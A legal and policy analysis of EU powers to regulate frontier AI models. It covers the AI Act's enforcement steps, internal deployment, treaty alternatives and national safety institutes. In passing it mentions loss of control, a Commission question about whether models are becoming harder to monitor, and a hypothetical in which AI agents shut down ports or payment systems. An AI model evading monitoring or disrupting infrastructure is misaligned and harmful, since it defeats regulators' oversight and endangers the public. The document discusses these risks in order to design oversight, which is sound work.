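The pressure on drug companies to cooperate does not carry over to AI developers. A drug company needs national health systems to pay for its product, so even a non-binding report can affect its income. An AI developer can sell directly to businesses and the public, so a system modelled on health technology assessment would have little leverage if the developer refused to give testers access. Common AI evaluations would therefore need to be backed by a requirement like medicines authorisation, so that a developer could not release a frontier model in the EU without completing the test.

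Health assessors review clinical trials that the company has already run, whereas AI evaluators may need to run new tests, with enough computing power and skilled staff to find abilities the developer missed. Their results can become outdated when the developer updates the model or gives it new tools. A procedure that took almost 17 months to produce its first report would be far too slow, although 19 days from authorisation to publication would be tolerable if testing began well before release.

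Secrecy is a harder problem. The Commission publishes the joint health report with the company's evidence and the comments received during its preparation, leaving out commercially confidential material. But publishing details of a dangerous AI capability could help an attacker, and publishing test questions would let developers train their models to pass. Authorities would probably need a full report for cleared officials and a short public version, which would make it harder for outside scientists to find mistakes. Some governments might also refuse to share results that reveal weaknesses in their own defences.

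The small number of frontier developers creates further difficulties. The health group publishes anonymous summaries of its advice to companies, but in AI a reader could often guess which developer a summary described. The health rules also bar representatives with financial interests that could affect their independence. A similar rule would exclude many AI specialists because they hold shares in a developer, and few qualified people could replace them. If one large developer withheld access, the evaluations could miss some of the most capable models in use. But having few developers also makes the workload manageable. Health authorities have to phase in their duties over five years because there are so many products, while an adequately staffed AI network could test every new frontier model from the start.

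## What does the AI Act's legal basis allow for frontier models, and what does it leave out?

The EU has gone further for frontier AI than for most fields where it relies on networks. Under the AI Act, which Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2024, developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to do so, without going through a national authority. But the Act is a market law, and its duties for models apply only if a company offers the model in the EU.

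### Why the Act rests on Article 114

The Act cites two treaty articles. Article 16 TFEU, on personal data, supports only its rules on three police uses of AI: identifying people remotely from biometric data, categorising them by such data, and assessing the risk an individual poses. All its rules on frontier models are based on Article 114.

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation and gives two motives for it. The EU wanted to protect health, safety and fundamental rights where existing law fell short, and it feared that member states would adopt conflicting rules. Article 114 requires the second motive, so Recital 3 notes that "certain Member States have already explored the adoption of national rules" and warns that the market may fragment. Under Recital 1, states may not restrict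 the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it, a free-movement guarantee that the 1998 tobacco directive lacked.

This would probably satisfy the Court, but the evidence is thin. The recital mentions only states exploring rules, not adopting them, and it names no state and no obstacle to trade. It also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, and not to the underlying models. The Commission's 2021 draft contained no rules on general-purpose models, and the legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. However, they defined the key term, systemic risk, as a risk that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of its effects on matters such as health, safety and public security.

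The period for challenging the Act directly ended in autumn 2024. A developer that is fined could still argue under Article 277 TFEU that the rule it broke is invalid, so the Court may yet have to examine this reasoning.

### Who can bind whom

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the *Meroni* limits on agencies do not apply to it. The other bodies mostly advise.

| Body | Who sits on it | Power over frontier models |
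|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | Supervises developers for the Commission, which can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines |
| AI Board | One representative of each member state | Advises; the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion on codes of practice |
| Scientific Panel | Independent experts | Can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model |
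| Advisory Forum | Companies, civil society and researchers | Advises |
| National market surveillance authorities | Regulators that each state appoints | Supervise many other AI systems; can only ask the Commission to act on a model |

Governments have less control here than in data protection, because the AI Board cannot outvote a Commission that is too lenient with a developer. The Board is at least becoming more permanent. In November 2026 it endorsed rules for electing a chair to a two-year term, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

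### How a broad duty becomes a specific rule

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The number of operations is commonly estimated as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) times the pieces of text in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion pieces of text, would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice can come before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact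 are equivalent.

The threshold may cover too many models and still miss some with frontier capabilities. In 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons, the law firm that publishes Out-Law, that many models probably exceeded it, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that experts and governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one by April 2026. If the threshold stays the same, the AI Office could have to divide its attention between dozens of ordinary models and the few dangerous ones.

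Articles 53 and 54 require documentation, a copyright policy and, for most foreign developers, a representative in the EU. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- Evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use.
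- Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The European Commission counts loss of control over a model as a systemic risk. But Article 55 does not say which tests a developer must run or what result is good enough. That detail comes from the voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025.

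Article 56(6) of the Act originally let the Commission approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that power. Its Recital 41 justifies the removal on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

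The Commission has two remaining ways to set detailed, binding common rules. It can adopt them by implementing act if the AI Office finds the code inadequate, but the Commission accepted the current code in August 2025. It can also ask Europe's standards organisations for a technical standard and, if they refuse or fail to deliver an acceptable one, adopt common specifications under Article 41. A developer would then have to follow the specifications or justify an equivalent alternative, as with medical devices. The second route is the most promising way to create a common frontier test under the present Act, but it is slow because the Commission has to wait for the standards organisations to refuse or fail.

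### From an information request to a fine

The Commission's powers over models are in Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101. It has exclusive competence and would normally use them in this order:

1. It requests documents and information under Article 91.
2. It evaluates the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint outside experts.
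3. It requests measures under Article 93. A developer may have to comply with a duty, mitigate a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
4. It imposes a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer that ignores a request for information, access or measures can be fined, so compliance is not voluntary. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum fine would be about €1.1 billion, or 3% of turnover. The maximum for prohibited AI practices is 7%.

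### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

Article 114 is the new regulation's only legal basis. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Office's new powers applied from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence and enforcement*.

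These powers mainly concern AI systems. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National regulators remain responsible for several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and most police use. Within its competence, the AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU, where it can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it could owe up to €5 million for each day of delay.

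The legislature did not change the articles on enforcement against models, which provide for neither on-site inspections nor periodic penalties. The lack of these powers may matter little in practice, because leading developers usually sell a chatbot or coding agent built on their own model, and the AI Office can inspect them as suppliers of that system. The new Article 75a lets the Office use what it finds for any purpose of the Act, which plausibly includes checking compliance with the model rules. But the new tools would not cover a developer that only licensed its model to others. They would also not reach a laboratory in California, because the power to enter premises applies only within the EU.

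The European Union also made the AI Office responsible for testing certain high-risk systems before release, but the Office must delegate the testing to approved private bodies. The developer pays, and the system may not enter the market until it passes. This covers systems that already need an outside assessment under the Act, not frontier models as such, and the underlying duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Still, this shows that the legislature considers Article 114 a sufficient basis for compulsory testing before release. The lack of such a test for frontier models is therefore a political choice that a qualified majority in the Council and a majority in Parliament could reverse.

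### Does the Act cover models that stay inside the company?

Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argued on The Platform Law Blog that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the Act. If so, an incident in a controlled test could escape regulation altogether. He thinks the EU's law on online platforms helps little, because it applies to a platform's services and not to internal models unconnected with them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, has claimed that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, and its text can support either view.

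Huijts starts from Article 2(1), which applies the Act to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". The July amendments left this wording unchanged, according to the redlined text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Placing on the market means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

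Virkkunen can point to Article 55, which expressly includes risks from a model's development. Under Recital 114, developers should take measures along a model's entire life cycle and evaluate it before release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the life cycle as beginning with the large initial training run and including the developer's later work on the same model. Signatories to the code similarly promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

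The two positions are partly about different models. If a developer releases a model in the EU, its duties can cover how it trained and tested that model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, separates these pre-release duties from the harder question of whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission's view of a model's life cycle could also matter, because if a company further trains a model it already sells and keeps the new version to itself, the Commission can treat both versions as one model.

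That leaves models that a company uses but has never sold. The period can be long even for a model that eventually reaches the public: OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. California's frontier AI law expressly covers internal use, but the EU Act does not mention it. Pistillo, who works at the safety research group Apollo Research, argues that the Act usually applies anyway. His argument runs roughly as follows:

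1. A company builds its new model into an internal tool, such as a coding agent for its engineers. Under Article 3(11), supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service.
2. Under recital 97, a model built into its developer's own system counts as placed on the market once the developer puts that system into service.
3. The model duties therefore apply, unless Article 2(6) exempts the model because the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research.

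According to Apollo Research's summary, on this view internal deployment triggers the Act and the research exemption is the exception. Pistillo would still exclude from the Act research and testing done before a model is deployed internally.

The second step is the weakest. Recital 97 goes on to exempt a model used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and it is hard to see how an engineer using her employer's tool amounts to supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity. Location is also a problem, because "own use in the Union" could include engineers in Paris or Dublin, but not a research team in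 San Francisco. Pistillo also relies on a provision about systems whose output is used in the EU, but that provision does not mention models.

The Commission's guidelines take a middle position and count some internal use as placing a model on the market, according to Freshfields, a law firm. Under their condition, which follows recital 97, the internal process must be essential to a product or service for others, or affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that answers a bank's customers through the bank's own software would qualify. A model that writes much of the code for its developer's next commercial release arguably would too, although the developer could reply that using the model was not essential because human engineers might have done the work more slowly. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement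 on them.

Virkkunen's claim therefore holds for models that reach the EU market and their later versions. It is too broad for models that developers use only for research, and Huijts is right that an incident involving such a model may lie outside the Act. Internal models that help make commercial products are the uncertain case, and probably the most important one at present.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) raises the opposite worry, arguing that the Act can reach research even in the United States and that researchers lack the time, money and expertise to comply. That is a good reason to keep a broad research exemption for universities, but a weaker one for exempting internal models above the compute threshold, since few universities could afford to train one.

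The legislature could settle much of this by amending the Act to cover internal use that supports commercial products. Article 114 would probably allow that amendment, but not one that extended the Act to experiments with no link to the market.

### National security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, and leaves the member states' national security powers untouched. Because of the word "exclusively", if a developer sells the same model to the public and to an air force, the Act still applies to the public version, but not to the air force's use. The Act very probably does not apply at all to a model built only for an intelligence agency.

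The Act's exclusion of military, defence and national security uses follows from the Treaty on European Union, so the legislature could narrow it only slightly. The exclusion also limits what the AI Office can learn, because the most dangerous cyber capabilities may first appear in a version of a model that only a defence ministry uses, and the Act does not require the ministry to tell the Office about them.

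### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission first sent information requests to more than 30 companies, then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. The follow-up questions, first reported by the news outlet Rapporteur and summarised by Uuk, concern how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices afterwards. The Commission also wants to know whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

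These requests do not settle the dispute over internal models. Both companies already sell models in the EU, so the Commission can ask whether their risk management meets Article 55 even if the incident began in an internal test. If a company refused to answer on the ground that the model was never released, it would raise the legal question openly.

In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use every step of the procedure, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

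That capacity is growing from a small base. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, says the AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers took effect, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The safety unit had little more than one specialist for each company that received a request, and evaluating a single frontier model can occupy a whole team. The July regulation requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

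Sixteen of the 27 member states also missed the August 2025 deadline to name a national authority, according to a report carried by the Armenian news site mitk.am. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen one, and the other ten had made only provisional choices. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the late governments. The Commission can still supervise frontier models, because it needs no national authority for that. The delay matters more for inspections, which may require local help, and for incident alerts, which a government without an authority has no obvious office to receive.

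### The three sample tasks under the Act

The Act already covers half of the incident-alert task by requiring developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Signatories of the code must send a first report within two days if a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act does not require the AI Office to alert all 27 governments, or the governments to alert one another. Even for high-risk systems, the AI Office has to inform only the member state where the developer or its representative is based. If that state is Ireland, Poland might learn of an attack on its hospitals from the press. The definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses. Under Article 114, the legislature could extend the reporting duty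 to near misses and require the AI Office to inform every member state, provided it left intelligence services free to decide what they share.

The Act requires release testing but does not prescribe a common test. Each developer evaluates its own model, chooses most of the methods and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it does not need the Commission's approval before release. The Commission could make methods more uniform through common specifications, and it can evaluate a model itself if it has grounds. The EU would have to amend the Act to introduce a compulsory test with a fixed pass mark, but it would not need a new treaty power.

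Stopping a model's development is the hardest thing to do under the Act. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but the developer may continue to train it or use it internally. Article 93 also lets the Commission demand "mitigation measures" against a serious systemic risk. Since Article 55 includes risks from development, the Commission could argue that suspending training is the only adequate mitigation for a particular model. The argument is reasonable for a model already on the EU market, particularly if the developer signed the code and so promised not to continue when risks are unacceptable. No court has tested it, and the Commission would first have to complete an evaluation, because the Act's rules on models include no power to order interim measures. The Commission cannot use this argument against a company that trains a model abroad, uses it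 only for its own research and sells nothing in the EU, even if the model seriously endangers European networks.

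## Which other EU treaty powers could carry a frontier AI safety body?

The AI Act is weakest on models that never reach a customer, because the internal market article gives the EU little power over them. Other treaty powers do not depend on a link to the market, but each has its own restriction, such as giving every government a veto or covering only funding. Governments can also act in smaller groups, inside or outside the EU institutions.

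### Emergency measures under Article 122

Article 122(1) TFEU lets the Council take "measures appropriate to the economic situation" in a spirit of solidarity between member states, in particular when certain products, notably energy, are in severely short supply. The Commission proposes the measures, the Council votes on them by qualified majority, and Parliament has no say. *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (European Parliament, 2025) describes the article as one for exceptional circumstances. Measures under it can bind companies. In 2022 the Council used it to cap the revenues of many electricity producers and to impose a levy on the surplus profits of oil and gas companies.

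The most useful model for AI is Council Regulation 2022/2372, on the supply of vaccines, medicines and equipment in a health emergency. Kurcz (2025), in *Health Emergency Response at EU Level*, explains how its dormant powers come into force:

1. The Commission recognises a public health emergency at EU level.
2. It proposes which measures to activate, such as a Health Crisis Board, joint purchasing or an inventory of factories that can make the products.
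3. The Council activates them, but only as far as the economic situation justifies.

Kurcz, who works for the Commission but writes in a personal capacity, sees a problem in the third step. Medicines are needed most urgently at the start of an outbreak, when the economy may not yet have suffered and the Commission has only past data, so it would have to justify a health measure with an economic forecast. He also points out that Article 122 does little for preparedness, the long-term work that determines how well a response goes.

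The Council could adopt a similar dormant framework for AI. If AI agents shut down ports or payment systems, the Council could activate joint purchasing of defensive tools and perhaps suspend use of the model responsible. The article would be much harder to apply to a dangerous training run that has not yet harmed anyone, because the Council would have to forecast economic damage from an event with no close precedent. Regular testing and monitoring would also be hard to justify as a response to an economic situation.

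Much of the preparation under the 2022 Regulation falls to the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), which is a Commission department despite its name. According to *HERA-lding more integration in health* (Godziewski and Rushton, 2024), the Commission created HERA by its own decision, without a vote in Parliament or the Council, because its preparedness work involved no new mandate. HERA has about €6 billion over six years and a board of Commission and national representatives. Godziewski and Rushton analysed four documents from its launch day and found that the Commission had justified HERA mainly by presenting epidemics as security threats. They think this raised the Commission's profile in health and made further integration easier, even though the EU gained no new powers.

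The Commission founded the AI Office in the same way in January 2024, months before the AI Act gave the office any rules to enforce. The Commission could set up a frontier AI emergency unit just as quickly. The unit could collect information, plan and advise, but any power over developers or governments would have to come from a separate law.

The Court is now considering how far the Council can use Article 122. The case concerns the Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which offers member states up to €150 billion in EU-backed loans for buying defence equipment. Parliament's legal committee found that Article 122 was not the appropriate legal basis for SAFE (Agence Europe, *European Parliament’s Committee on Legal Affairs considers use of Article 122 inappropriate*). It then recommended legal action by 20 votes to none, with three abstentions (Eunews, 2025). Parliament brought the case in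 August 2025 but asked the Court to keep SAFE in effect until it rules (European Parliament, *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*).

Parliament argues that SAFE is industrial policy. It also claims that the Council did not adequately explain its choice of article, according to the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025). In a 2026 paper for the European military cooperation body Finabel, Chieze accepts that SAFE's aims resemble those of the industry article but expects the Court to uphold SAFE. She also worries that emergency procedures are becoming normal. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, traces that trend from the pandemic through the energy crisis.

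The case still appears to be pending. A ruling for the Council would make it easier to fund AI defences under Article 122, but it would not settle whether the Council could impose safety duties on developers, since SAFE is a voluntary loan scheme. If Parliament wins, an AI "emergency" measure that looks like ordinary safety policy would be open to the same challenge.

### The flexibility clause in Article 352

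Article 352 TFEU lets the EU act when this is necessary to achieve a treaty objective, within the policies the treaties define, and no other article gives it the power. The Council must be unanimous and Parliament must consent, so Parliament can reject a measure but cannot amend it. Germany's government may vote for such a measure only after its parliament has passed a law authorising it. In 2007 the EU used the clause's predecessor to found the Fundamental Rights Agency, which collects data and advises but cannot give governments orders.

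The clause has three limits. The EU cannot use it to harmonise national laws where the treaties exclude harmonisation, so it could not turn the health power in Article 168(5) into a power to set binding health rules. Nor can the EU use it to pursue the objectives of the common foreign and security policy. In Opinion 2/94 (1996), the Court held that the clause cannot widen the EU's powers beyond the general framework of the treaties, which would amount to amending them.

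These limits leave room for frontier AI rules. No treaty article excludes harmonising AI safety rules as such, and the EU's objectives include security, the well-being of its peoples and scientific progress. The clause could plausibly support binding alerts, release tests and a power to halt an internal research model that Article 114 does not reach. Opponents would argue that a general power over private research lies outside the policies in the treaties, and the Court might agree. The veto is the bigger obstacle, because a single government could block the whole measure to protect a national developer.

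### Funding under Articles 173, 182 and 187

Article 173 lets Parliament and the Council support industrial competitiveness through the ordinary legislative procedure, but not by harmonising national laws. It is part of the legal basis for the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre in Bucharest, which manages EU funding for cybersecurity.

Under Article 182, Parliament and the Council adopt the EU's multi-year research programme, currently Horizon Europe. Article 187 lets the EU set up joint undertakings, which are separate legal bodies that carry out research programmes, usually with companies or governments as partners. The Council creates them by qualified majority, and Parliament gives only an opinion. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys and runs European supercomputers, is the obvious model for an AI testing laboratory with its own computing power.

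RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, could develop into a body of this kind. The Commission launched it as a pilot in November 2025 to bring together computing power, data and researchers. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, had proposed in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* that RAISE be independent of the Commission, perhaps as a joint undertaking, so that it could hire faster and pay enough to attract leading researchers. The Centre wants a central laboratory and a network of outside teams to work on trustworthy general-purpose models. It also suggests research on chips with built-in monitoring, which could one day help governments check compliance with an international AI agreement.

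A body of this kind could develop common tests, pay national institutes to run them and publish the results, but it could not regulate developers. It could use contracts to require companies that use its computers to test their models and report incidents. That would work for a European start-up that needs cheap computing time, but the largest American developers have their own data centres and could decline.

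### Could export controls cover model weights?

Article 207 gives the EU exclusive competence over trade policy. Parliament and the Council adopt the main trade regulations by the ordinary legislative procedure. The EU can use this power for security reasons. In *Werner* (C-70/94), a 1995 case about a German company that wanted to export a vacuum furnace to Libya, the Court held that an export restriction still falls under trade policy even if it serves foreign policy or security aims.

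Regulation 2021/821 controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Companies need a licence from a national authority to export anything on a common list. The list includes software and technology, and sending a controlled file electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make an AI model work, could fit this system, but the 2025 list had no entry for them as such, so lawyers would have to argue whether they are "software" or "technology" under definitions written for other things. The Commission can update the list by delegated act, but only to reflect commitments made in international export-control arrangements. Parliament and the Council could go further by amending the Regulation. A member state can also require licences for unlisted items on grounds of public security, and other states may then apply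 its list to exports from their own territory.

In January 2025 the United States published a rule controlling exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. A European rule would also have difficulty with openly published weights, because the dual-use list generally exempts software and technology in the public domain. It would not clearly cover a customer abroad who uses a model over the internet while the weights stay in Europe, either.

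Trade policy could therefore help stop a dangerous model from leaving the EU, and a licensing authority could ask for test results before approving an export. Export controls could not stop the developer from training the model or using it within the EU. The bigger limit is that most leading developers are American, so an EU export licence would affect few of the most capable models. In 2026 Europe was mainly subject to export controls imposed by others. Temporary American restrictions added to European governments' concern about access to frontier models, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026).

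### Euratom, a treaty for one hazardous technology

The Euratom Treaty of 1957 shows what governments can agree to when they write a treaty for a single technology. Euratom is legally separate from the EU but has the same member states and institutions. Its powers cover only nuclear matters and could not apply to AI directly, but several have close equivalents in the three sample tasks.

The Council sets basic radiation safety standards under Article 31 by qualified majority, after hearing Parliament's opinion. In 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, it used this article to create an alert duty. A government that takes widespread measures to protect the public from radiation must immediately notify the Commission and any member states likely to be affected.

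Article 34 of the Euratom Treaty comes closest to a check on dangerous AI training. A member state that plans to host a "particularly dangerous" nuclear experiment must take extra safety measures and first obtain the Commission's opinion on them. It needs the Commission's assent if the effects are liable to reach other member states. The duty depends on the experiment's danger, whether or not anyone will sell the result.

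Euratom also has strong powers over companies. Commission inspectors have access to sites, data and staff to check that nuclear material is used only as declared. If a company breaks these rules, Article 83 allows the Commission to withdraw its nuclear material or place the company under outside administration for up to four months. The Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under administration in 1990 after an undeclared shipment of nuclear material from its plant to the United States.

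An AI treaty could not copy all of this. Inspectors can weigh and count uranium, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in secret, so inspectors would probably have to track advanced chips and large data centres instead. Military work would be another gap, since the Court held in a 2005 case about a naval training reactor in London that the Euratom Treaty does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy. The founding governments accepted inspections as part of a bargain that also promised them shared research and a growing nuclear industry. All 27 member states would have to agree to add similar powers over AI to the EU's own treaties, and they might well want comparable benefits, such as access to shared computing power.

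### Action by willing governments

#### Enhanced cooperation

Enhanced cooperation needs at least nine member states, and the resulting law binds only the states that take part. The Council can authorise it only as a last resort, normally by qualified majority and with Parliament's consent. Twenty-five governments used the procedure to create a unitary patent after Spain and Italy blocked an EU-wide agreement in a dispute over the patent's languages. The Court rejected both countries' challenges in 2013.

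Enhanced cooperation on AI would be limited to existing EU powers. The main obstacle beyond that is Article 326 TFEU, which forbids enhanced cooperation from creating barriers to trade between member states. A release test that applied in only nine countries would be hard to defend, because a model could be legal in Austria and illegal in Germany, which is the problem Article 114 exists to solve. Incident alerts and joint laboratories would not raise this problem.

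#### A separate treaty

Member states can also make a treaty among themselves. The euro-area countries created the European Stability Mechanism, a rescue fund for governments, this way in 2012. Thomas Pringle, a member of the Irish parliament, argued that the treaty encroached on the EU's powers. The Court disagreed in *Pringle* (C-370/12, 2012), reasoning that the EU treaties gave the EU no specific power to set up such a fund, so the states had kept theirs.

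*Pringle* also allows the members of a separate treaty to use EU institutions. The Commission may carry out tasks for the rescue fund as long as these do not change the essential character of its role under the EU treaties. The Court stressed that these tasks did not give the Commission any power to make decisions of its own. An AI treaty could therefore ask the AI Office to evaluate models, while a board of the participating governments decided whether to issue a halt order. The members could choose their own voting rules, as the rescue fund did when it allowed urgent decisions by 85% of the votes. Under Article 273 TFEU, they could also agree to let the Court of Justice settle disputes between them.

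The main legal risk is conflict with the AI Act. *Pringle* confirms that member states may not make agreements among themselves that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. A treaty that added a release test for commercial models would probably do that. Member states have more room to make a treaty on models used only for research, which the Act largely does not regulate. A developer could argue that the Act exempts research deliberately, to protect scientific freedom, and that a power to halt it would undermine this choice. The governments would have the better argument if their treaty covered only experiments that threatened serious harm across borders, since the exemption was hardly meant to protect such experiments.

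#### Cooperation between national institutes

The least formal option is for national testing institutes to work together. Germany's National Security Council, a committee chaired by the chancellor, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up such an institute. AISI Deutschland began work in Berlin on 31 August, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. For now it relies on the Federal Office for Information Security to handle attacks and misuse, and on the Federal Network Agency to handle unintended failures.

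Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute has no regulatory powers (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). Its supporters see this as an advantage, because developers may share more with scientists who cannot fine them. Industry groups therefore want it clearly separated from the two regulators that currently form its core. Pralle and colleagues suggest turning it into a company owned by the federal government. Bitkom, the German IT industry association, also wants it to offer salaries above public pay scales to recruit experts able to test models on equal terms with developers, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. In October the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding (Deutscher Bundestag, *Schrittweiser Ausbau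 des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI*, 2026).

ABC Color's *Alemania y Francia acuerdan más cooperación en materia de seguridad* (2026) reports that France and Germany agreed in July that the institute would work with INESIA, the French body for AI evaluation and security. Such cooperation can start quickly and extend to Britain, whose institute already tests models before release. But a joint declaration does not oblige either government to disclose an incident, and neither institute has any legal power over developers to pass on to the other.

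On 13 November the Bundestag debated a Green motion for binding safety requirements for autonomous AI, an independent testing institute, and an examination of how to interrupt and shut down dangerous systems, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026). The motion went to committee. Any resulting German law could not override the AI Act.

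### What the July 2026 action plan does without new duties

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no new legal duties and proposes no new legislation. It is a communication, a policy document that the Commission can publish without a vote in Parliament or the Council. The Commission says the plan builds on existing laws, including the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products.

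For release testing, the plan calls for a secure testing platform by the end of 2026 and criteria for independent evaluators by 2027. The Commission and ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency, are also due to publish a blueprint by the end of 2026 for how developers can give defenders access to advanced models. The blueprint should include contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission will also explore joint funding or purchasing with member states.

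The plan could improve incident reporting by updating the platform where the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report certain vulnerabilities. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks this could be one of the plan's most important parts, because AI can find flaws much faster than companies can investigate them, and the reports could overwhelm ENISA. But the platform covers only vulnerabilities and security incidents in digital products, so it would miss many failures in an AI developer's own experiments.

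Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations and notes that Brussels relies on negotiated access to American models. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to control developers. The plan is still useful preparation, since a future law on release testing would need qualified evaluators and a secure place to run the tests.

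### How the powers compare on the three tasks

The entries for a new treaty and Article 352 describe what is legally possible, which is much more than governments are likely to agree to soon.

| Legal route | Who must agree | Incident alerts | Release testing | Halt orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 122 | Council by qualified majority; Parliament has no vote | Possible during an economic emergency | Poor fit for a permanent duty | Possibly, for a limited time and to prevent economic harm |
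| Article 352 | Every government; Parliament must consent | Yes | Yes, in principle | Plausible even for internal research, but open to challenge |
| Articles 173, 182 and 187 | Council by qualified majority; Parliament decides jointly under 173 and 182 but only gives an opinion under 187 | Can fund a network | Can fund tests or require them in contracts | No |
| Article 207 | Council by qualified majority, with Parliament | Only information linked to trade controls | Can be a condition of an export licence | Can block the export of weights, but not training |
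| New treaty powers modelled on Euratom | All 27 states | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the treaty grants the power |
| Enhanced cooperation | At least nine states, with Council authorisation and normally Parliament's consent | Yes, between participants | Doubtful, because it may obstruct trade | Only if an existing EU power allows it |
| Separate treaty between member states | The states that join | Yes, between members | Probably conflicts with the AI Act for commercial models | Possible for research models outside the Act |
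| National institutes | Each government for itself | Voluntary | Voluntary, unless national law requires it | No |
| July 2026 action plan | The Commission alone | Improves an existing reporting platform | Prepares evaluators and facilities | No |

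## How do international bodies get the power to bind states?

International organisations, including the EU, get their powers from treaties that states have accepted. There is no world legislature that can impose a rule on a state against its will. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most treaty law, a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without that state's consent. An ordinary treaty, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, therefore binds only the states that ratify it by giving formal consent, often after a vote in parliament.

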